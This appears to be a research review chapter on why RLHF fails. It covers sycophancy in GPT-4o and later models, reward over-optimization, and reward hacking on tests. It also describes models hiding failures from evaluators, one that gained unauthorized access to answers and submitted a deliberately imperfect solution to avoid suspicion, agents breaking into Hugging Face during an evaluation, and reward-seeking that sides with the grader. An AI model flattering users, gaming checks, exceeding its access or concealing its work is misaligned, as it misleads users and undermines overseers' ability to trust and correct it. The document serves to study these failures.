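The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

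OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several signals already combined in training. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favor agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

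Suppose the primary signal scores correction 0.5 points above agreement, while a new signal, user ratings, scores agreement 1 point above correction. If ratings make up 20 percent of the combined reward, agreement scores 0.2 points below correction, and training at $\beta = 2$ lowers the rate of agreement from 30 to about 22 percent. If they make up half, agreement scores 0.25 points above correction, and its rate rises to about 41 percent. Training increases agreement whenever ratings make up more than a third of the reward.

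Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. An independent evaluator would share that preference only if they happened to have the same misconception. A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so the episode is consistent with the conjecture. It doesn't test the conjecture, though, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data.

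Human feedback failed again when OpenAI was deciding whether to release the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The trials couldn't have served as an independent check, because they relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

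All this favors the view that blames the feedback, since OpenAI fixed the model by going back to a version trained with a different mix of rewards, not by switching to a new formalism. But OpenAI also wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, a point that advocates of assistance games would make too. A reward signal built directly from thumbs-up ratings leaves little room for interpretation, whereas an assistance game would treat a thumbs-up only as evidence about what the user wants.

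In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

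### Sycophancy in more recent models

These efforts haven't eliminated the problem. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who makes a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false claim, or endorsed the user's stereotype, as a general truth.

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
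|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The rates for false claims include between 2 and 8 percent of cases in which the model did not give the correct answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its result. Few users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures, which are already high, are probably closer to ordinary use.

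In the collapses that Tang and colleagues analyzed, the model's reasoning, where they could read it, still contained the correct position 50 to 89 percent of the time. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed without one. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain most of these failures. This doesn't establish which stage of training caused them, but we would expect such failures from training that rewards agreeable replies without making the model believe them.

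Some sycophancy may enter after training. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum, and compared the consumer apps with the interfaces that developers use. They measured whether the models validated the writer, softened criticism, accepted the writer's framing, or sided with both parties when each told the story. The combined rate on these four measures was higher in the app for ChatGPT-5.3 (81.6 percent, against 63.6 percent through the developer interface), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63.8 against 45.4), and Gemini 3 Flash (57.4 against 47.1), but lower in the app for DeepSeek V4 Flash (60.5 against 68.3).

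Klem and Peters suspect that the instructions companies give their apps encourage warmth, but the study could not isolate the cause. Its measures count as sycophantic some replies that many people would consider tactful. Siding with both parties is harder to defend, and the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps did this more often than the developer interfaces did.

### Whether users prefer it

Developers have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy if users like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, reports that people clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, and warns that this preference could reward developers for building it. Later experiments mostly support this, with some qualifications.

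In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk with three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

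Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with it or get feedback on their emails. When a simulated user pushed back on factual answers, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the model without special instructions and 8.7 percent for a strongly sycophantic version. But the participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not detectably raise its ratings. Ordinary training may have already made the model about as agreeable as users like, though a study of this size could also have missed a small difference.

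OpenAI plans to emphasize long-term satisfaction, but users may keep preferring a sycophantic assistant over time. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which those with a sycophantic assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than those with a neutral one did. They also felt increasingly understood by the assistant, but reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A developer who waited three weeks and then asked users how they liked the assistant would still have rewarded sycophancy.

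### Discounting the bias

Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modeling, and take this as support for training that relies less on human judgments. The best reply is that an assistant with a better model of humans could attribute some of those judgments to a habit of siding with the user and give them less weight.

For this it needs to know how strong the habit is. Suppose evaluators see the muscle question twice. When the user believes the myth, they prefer the agreeing reply 62 percent of the time, a log-odds of 0.5. When she believes the truth, they prefer the agreeing reply 82 percent of the time, a log-odds of 1.5. If $b$ is the bonus for agreeing with the user and $q$ is the evaluators' preference for the true answer, then

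$$b - q = 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad b + q = 1.5,$$

which gives $b = 1$ and $q = 0.5$. The evaluators do favor the truth, but their habit of siding with the user hides it. Subtracting the bonus turns the gap on the original question from $+0.5$ to $-0.5$, and training at $\beta = 2$ then lowers agreement with the myth to 14 percent instead of raising it to 54 percent. The first set of verdicts alone could not have supported this correction, because a bonus of 1 with a preference for truth of 0.5 fits it no better than a bonus of 0.5 with no preference for truth at all.

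An assistance game can include such a correction in the human model it already requires, but RLHF can use a correction too. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that endorse a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, that penalty is 0.5, which keeps agreement at the starting model's 30 percent but doesn't reduce it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect endorsement, and strong optimization may produce a policy that agrees in ways the detector misses.

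Neither version helps when evaluators believe the myth. They would prefer the false answer whichever side the user took, so $q$ would be negative. An assistant that had correctly removed the bonus for agreement would still infer that people want to be told that muscle turns into fat.

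## Reward hacking when the feedback is correct or no human gives it

If RLHF fails mostly because models learn from evaluators' mistakes, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat, then most of its failures should disappear when every verdict is correct. No group of people can judge every output correctly, but an experiment can use a computer as the evaluator. Developers also train many models on automatic checks, with no person judging each output.

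### Over-optimizing a reward learned from perfect labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human evaluators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the reply it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$N$ sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

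These labels contained no careless errors, shared biases or hidden information. Even so, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimization.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

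The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast the gold score improves at the start, and $b$ describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement.

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ in the best-of-$N$ curve. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which means picking the best of about 150 replies. Picking the best of 60,000 replies lowers the gold score to about 0.66, even though the chosen reply has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results at $N = 60{,}000$.

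Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes. One is noise in the proxy. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, a reply that scores four points above average is only about two points better than average. This noise makes the proxy overrate high-scoring replies, but it can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, replies unlike any in the training data. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true throughout its training data, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

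Proxies did better when they were larger or were trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times gave no improvement.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. This is mild evidence against the idea that more capable policies automatically exploit a reward model more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

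In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Collecting fresh labels during training looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $b\,d \ln k$. With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 5$, using two rounds instead of one adds about 1.4 points. The calculation assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It supports the complaint that RLHF treats a learned reward as settled, because the labels are equally accurate in both cases and only their timing differs.

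### Later results on over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimization also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimization, which don't use a separate reward model. The rate at which GPT-4 preferred their output to a human answer followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the length of replies did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Removing the separate reward model isn't enough because the policy is still fitted to a limited set of comparisons and can drift away from the replies they cover.

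In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explicitly included the amount of preference data in the scaling law. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The new law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results and held across model sizes, noise levels and optimization methods.

Someone who blames the feedback can reasonably count having too little of it as a limit of feedback, since human comparisons cost money. But this limit calls for more comparisons rather than more careful evaluators. Gao and colleagues' proxies would not have benefited from more careful evaluators, but they would have from more comparisons, especially of the unusual replies that optimization produces.

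These experiments also don't measure how much human error adds to over-optimization. Gao and colleagues point out that the gap between people's labels and what people want is a separate source of it, which their design leaves out.

### Leaving out something people value

The travel assistant whose reward left out meals is a case of a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

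In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes this reward.

If the process settles down, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in the reward, and score higher.

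Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, with no attribute allowed below zero.

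| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimization benefits everyone, but the second half leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing. Gao and colleagues note that their curves look very similar to those in this theory.

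The loss in the table is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved when the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, no attribute can go to an extreme without utility eventually falling below that level. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimization ends below any level of utility you name, whichever attributes the reward includes. If the condition doesn't hold, the guarantee fails for some incomplete reward.

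For example, suppose utility is $x + y$, where $x$ is a measured attribute and $y$ an omitted one, with the constraint $e^x + e^y \le 2$. Both start at 0. Lowering $y$ to $-5$ lets the robot raise $x$ to about 0.690. Lowering $y$ further, to $-10$, raises $x$ by only about 0.003 more, but a robot that maximizes only $x$ will still do it, because the reward doesn't penalize lowering $y$. Utility falls from 0 to about $-9.3$.

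A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward that is correct except for a little credit for a useful intermediate step. Suppose the real goal is worth 100 points, and after reaching it the agent typically needs 100 steps before it can try again. Pursuing the goal then earns about 1 point per step. If the reward also gives 5 points for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there and never reach the goal. The paper proves that even slight credit of this kind can cause severe misalignment.

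### Reward hacking when a computer does the checking

Verifiable rewards come from a check such as a unit test or a proof checker. A model can't earn them by flattering a person, but it can pass a test without doing the job, for example by storing the expected answers in its code. This counts against the view that human approval is the main problem, because if it were, training on these rewards ought to be much safer.

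*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking appears in the model cards for recent frontier models, the documents in which developers describe new models and their test results. It adds that hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable, and that some have caused incidents outside the laboratory. As an example, it cites OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

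Models sometimes hide their reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. The model then submitted an imperfect solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

Reward hacking can also occur when the developer knows the right answer. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model to find hidden bad behavior in other models. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward on models in which they had planted a known behavior. The auditor hacked both rewards, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

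Rosu and Wang did better when a judge model compared two investigations of the same target and picked the better one, though they also had to include harmless targets to keep the auditor from raising false alarms. This reward was closer to ordinary RLHF than their pass-or-fail check was. A comparison can reflect how an auditor reached its conclusion, while a lucky or unsupported conclusion could apparently pass the check.

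Developers can add a monitor that detects reward hacking and lowers the reward, but Hu and colleagues warn that monitors make mistakes, and that penalizing the hacks a monitor catches can teach a model to hack in ways it misses. They propose keeping the faulty reward and imperfect monitor but letting the model learn from detected hacks only in a designated set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, removing these parameters prevented reward hacks, including ones the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

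### Models that side with their grader

None of the reward hacking described so far requires a model to know that it is being rewarded. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game hacked its reward by circling to collect points, although it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might consider hardcoding the answers to some tests, decide that the grader would probably notice, and solve the task properly.

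Højmark and colleagues explain that when the grader rewards what the developer intends, the second model behaves identically to one whose goal is simply to do the task. Correct feedback therefore can't separate the two, so the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers put these claims in training documents because the model might recognize them as a test if they appeared in a prompt. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking its promise to a supervisor to be honest.

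The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

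Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in style choices, such as whether to write loops or a more compact alternative. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the results changed little during training. These results don't show how the released o3, which did have safety training, would behave.

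Reward-hacking training made a model much more sensitive to its grader's supposed preference. On average, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward that preference by 33 percentage points, and a version that had been through this training shifted by 86.

Reinforcement learning may not turn every model into a reward-seeker. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect.

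These findings pose a problem for both views. Better evaluators would not penalize a reward-seeker that correctly predicts their verdicts. The late version of o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its choice conflicted with what its developers wanted, so more information about their goals might not have changed its behavior.

### When training favors reward-seeking

A behavior can spread during training even if the reward never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In a small simulated policy, a trait that accompanied good actions became more common as training rewarded those actions. A trait could not spread if no action displayed it, even if it would have been closely linked to reward. Agreement with users spreads in the same way when it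 accompanies high scores.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several laboratories, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes. If they all involve the same type of task, a trick that works only on that type can be rewarded 10,000 times. If they cover 100 types of task equally, each such trick can be rewarded only 100 times, but the habit of working out what the grader checks can still be rewarded in every episode. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

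Doing what the developer intends also works across many environments, so variety should favor it too. But in environments with a flawed check, a reward-seeker earns more reward than a model that does the job properly. Adding more environments with the same kinds of flaw therefore doesn't solve the problem. Removing the flaws takes away the reward-seeker's advantage, but doesn't necessarily change the behavior the model has already learned.

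### Treating a reward as evidence

If people can't write complete rewards, a system could treat the reward it gets as evidence about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed this approach. In its example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. The robot later comes to some lava, which Alice didn't consider when she designed the reward. A robot that maximizes the stated reward may drive straight through. But a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior on grass and dirt, so a robot that treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wants can't conclude that lava is safe.

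Let $\tilde r$ be the stated reward, $r^*$ the true one, and $\tilde M$ the setting the designer had in mind. Inverse reward design assumes that

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a course of behavior, and $\pi$ describes how the designer expects the robot to behave under the stated reward. Designers are likely to choose a reward that produces truly good behavior in that setting, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over true rewards.

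The calculation is hard because it covers all the rewards the designer might have written instead. In one approximation, the robot works out what it would do in the original setting under the stated reward, then treats this behavior as a demonstration by an expert. It counts the behavior as more demonstrations when it assumes the designer is more reliable.

In small simulated worlds, a robot that used such approximations and planned cautiously did substantially better than one that took its reward literally. The lava problem came from an omission, but the method also helped with a kind of reward hacking. When two sensors disagreed about whether a location was a target, the robot went to a target that both agreed on.

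### An incomplete set of tests

Suppose a developer asks for a program that puts a mailing list in alphabetical order and supplies three test lists, none of which contains a repeated name. A program that sorts the list and keeps repeated names passes every test, as does one that sorts the list and removes them, and one that only returns the three expected answers without sorting anything. All three get the same score, so a policy that maximizes the test score could produce any of them.

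Inverse reward design starts with possible goals. Say there is a 60 percent chance that the developer wants to keep repeated names, a 35 percent chance that she wants to remove them, and a 5 percent chance that she really cares only about the three test lists. The tests don't change these probabilities, because all three goals agree about the lists she tested. If a program is worth 1 when it meets her goal and 0 otherwise, the expected values are:

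- 0.65 for the program that keeps repeated names;
- 0.40 for the program that removes them;
- 0.05 for the three stored answers.

Asking her which she wants would be worth 0.9 if the question subtracts 0.1, so a system that can ask should do so. Either way, it has no reason to store the answers.

Now suppose she adds a fourth test, where the list has a repeated name and the expected answer keeps it. A program that passes this test is right on all four lists if she wants to keep repeated names, and on three out of four if she wants to remove them. With $\beta = 4$, the odds that she wants to keep them rise from about 1.7 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1. With $\beta = 20$, they rise to about 250 to 1. In both cases the system still gives some probability to her wanting to remove them, because she might have written the expected answer by mistake.

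In the version with three tests, the result depended entirely on the prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says the method needs a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it. The method also needs information about which situations the designer considered and how she expected the system to behave. If the system wrongly treated repeated names as a case she had considered and chosen not to test, it could reach the wrong conclusion. As in the experiments with GOOD, the list of possible goals must also include the right one.

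Language models probably know enough about programming to supply a reasonable prior over possible goals, but using it in training is harder. If the developer still rewards only passing tests, a model gets no reward for honoring the intended goal. To reward the average over possible goals, she would need a way to check each one, such as running the code on a list with repeated names, which would more or less mean writing the missing test.

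Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design includes the uncertainty about the reward that RLHF leaves out, but it doesn't require learning and acting to happen together. The robot first infers a distribution over rewards from a reward written in advance, then plans using that distribution.

### Whether a bad test is a human error

Defenders of the feedback view can say, often rightly, that the missing test was the developer's mistake, and adding the test would fix this particular hack. But omitting a test is a different kind of mistake from preferring a flattering reply, because the developer made no wrong judgment and all three expected answers were correct.

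*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward to writing a contract, since both require translating a goal into rules that others can carry out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who draw on the same comparison, note that contracts can be incomplete because the parties make an error, or because a term would be too hard to enforce or too much work to think through and write down. A developer is sensible not to spend a year writing tests for a small program, but the program can still exploit gaps in the tests.

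If every incomplete reward counts as human error, the feedback view can explain any failure, because people choose everything about how a system is trained. Choosing to maximize a fixed reward would also count as human error, which is what critics of the formalism say it is.

Their claim that maximizing any fixed proxy is the mistake is too broad. A proof checker is a fixed proxy, and a proof that passes it does prove the stated theorem, though someone may have stated the wrong theorem. Maximizing a proxy also helped people early in Gao and colleagues' curves and in the first half of the website example. The trouble came from continuing to maximize after the proxy had stopped tracking what people wanted.

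The critics have a stronger argument when they say that a system should be able to learn that its reward has become misleading. Gao and colleagues' calculation about fresh labels supports this, and so does the website example, where someone could have added diversity and well-being to the reward partway through. But someone would first have had to notice that they were falling. A system that keeps revising its reward keeps needing new information about what people value, and most of that information would have to come from people when the attributes are as hard to measure as community well-being.

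## When evaluators cannot see or check what the model did

People can only report problems they notice, and assistants now do much of their work out of sight. For example, when an assistant installs software, it runs commands in the background and the user sees only a log or a short summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only part of what happened.

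### Rewarding how good the behavior looks

Let $s$ be everything that happened during a task and $o$ the part the evaluator saw. The evaluator has beliefs $B(s' \mid o)$ about what could have produced $o$, and judges the work by its average true return under those beliefs:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\big[G(s')\big].$$

Here $G$ is the true return, the total reward the person would assign if they knew everything. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose between two pieces of work by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these averages. Ordinary RLHF takes the choices as judgments of what really happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper on evaluators' beliefs, describes this as treating those beliefs as accurate and hoping for the best. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$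 instead of $G$, and the policy it favors maximizes

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big]$$

instead of the true average return $J(\pi)$. In other words, training maximizes how good the behavior looks. The evaluators in this model aren't biased about what they want. They just have to guess at what they can't see.

They can guess too high or too low, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

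$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

$\bar E^{+}(\pi)$ and $\bar E^{-}(\pi)$ are how much evaluators overrate and underrate a policy, averaged over everything it might do. Compared with some reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overrate it more (higher $\bar E^{+}$) and it looks better to them (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). It shows overjustification if evaluators underrate it less (lower $\bar E^{-}$) but it does worse work (lower $J$). For example, a doctoral student overjustifies if she spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

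Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If a policy $\pi^{*}$ is truly optimal but doesn't maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, and a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but isn't truly optimal, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^{*}$.

The reason is short. For every policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi).$$

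Switching from $\pi^{*}$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, either overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation along with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation along with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

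The theorem doesn't say how large the loss is. The same problem arises in direct preference optimization.

### How suspicious an evaluator has to be

Lang and colleagues give an example in which an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The assistant can discard any error message by adding a short instruction to the command, and the evaluator sees only the log.

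| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped | Drivers only | $1$ |
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | $11$ |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers and an error | $-4$ |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | $-4 - r$ |

The number $r$ is how much the user dislikes having a failure hidden, on top of the failure itself.

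A log that shows only the drivers is ambiguous. If the evaluator suspects with probability $p_H$ that it conceals a failure, it looks worth

$$(1 - p_H) \times 1 + p_H \times (-4 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r).$$

A failure with a visible error looks worth $-4$. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

In the experiments $r = 1$, so the policy stops hiding errors only if the evaluator is more than 83 percent sure that a log showing no errors comes from a run that failed. The threshold falls to 50 percent if $r = 5$ and to 20 percent if $r = 20$.

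Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, $r = 1$, and the evaluator's suspicion is 50 percent. Logging errors honestly is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding them is worth only 3.0, but looks to the evaluator as if it were worth 4.5. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, the resulting policy switched from hiding to honest logging exactly where the formula predicted.

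The evaluator's 50 percent suspicion is far too low for this policy. The assistant hides every error, so whenever a log shows only the drivers, it has hidden a failure. An evaluator who found this out would start to penalize such logs, so new comparisons could correct the policy. Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. They call this case unrealistic, but the result supports the complaint that RLHF treats a learned reward as settled.

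More suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time, so the assistant should install the drivers and stop, which is worth $1$. If the evaluator is 90 percent suspicious, stopping looks worth $-4.4$, because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. RLHF then prefers an open attempt to install CUDA, whose real and apparent values are both $-2.5$. The assistant attempts a job that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF choose to stop. It prefers an attempt that hides failures if the evaluator is trusting enough, and an open attempt otherwise.

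An evaluator's trust can also lead an assistant to skip work. In another of their examples, the assistant should install the NumPy package with default settings, which log only errors. An empty log could therefore mean that the installation worked or that the assistant never tried. Suppose the installation has a 50 percent chance of success and a long log loses 1 point because the user dislikes it. If the evaluator thinks an empty log is more than 30 percent likely to mean success, RLHF favors skipping the installation. Below 30 percent, it favors installing the package with a long log. It never favors the default installation the user wants.

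These examples leave out some things that matter in practice. The assistant in them can't describe its own work, since the log depends only on what happened, whereas a chatbot can claim that it booked the table whether or not it did. Evaluators who see everything may also mispredict what it will lead to. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a correct account of the evaluator's beliefs, it usually found the best policy in these examples, but such an account can still leave the true reward undetermined.

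### Testing it on people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python code to solve an algorithmic problem. The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

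For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They didn't have enough human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they simulated human evaluators. Because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

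They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 experienced student programmers to judge the code, allowing ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
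|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the outputs were hardly any more correct. When training used the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance on the reading task.

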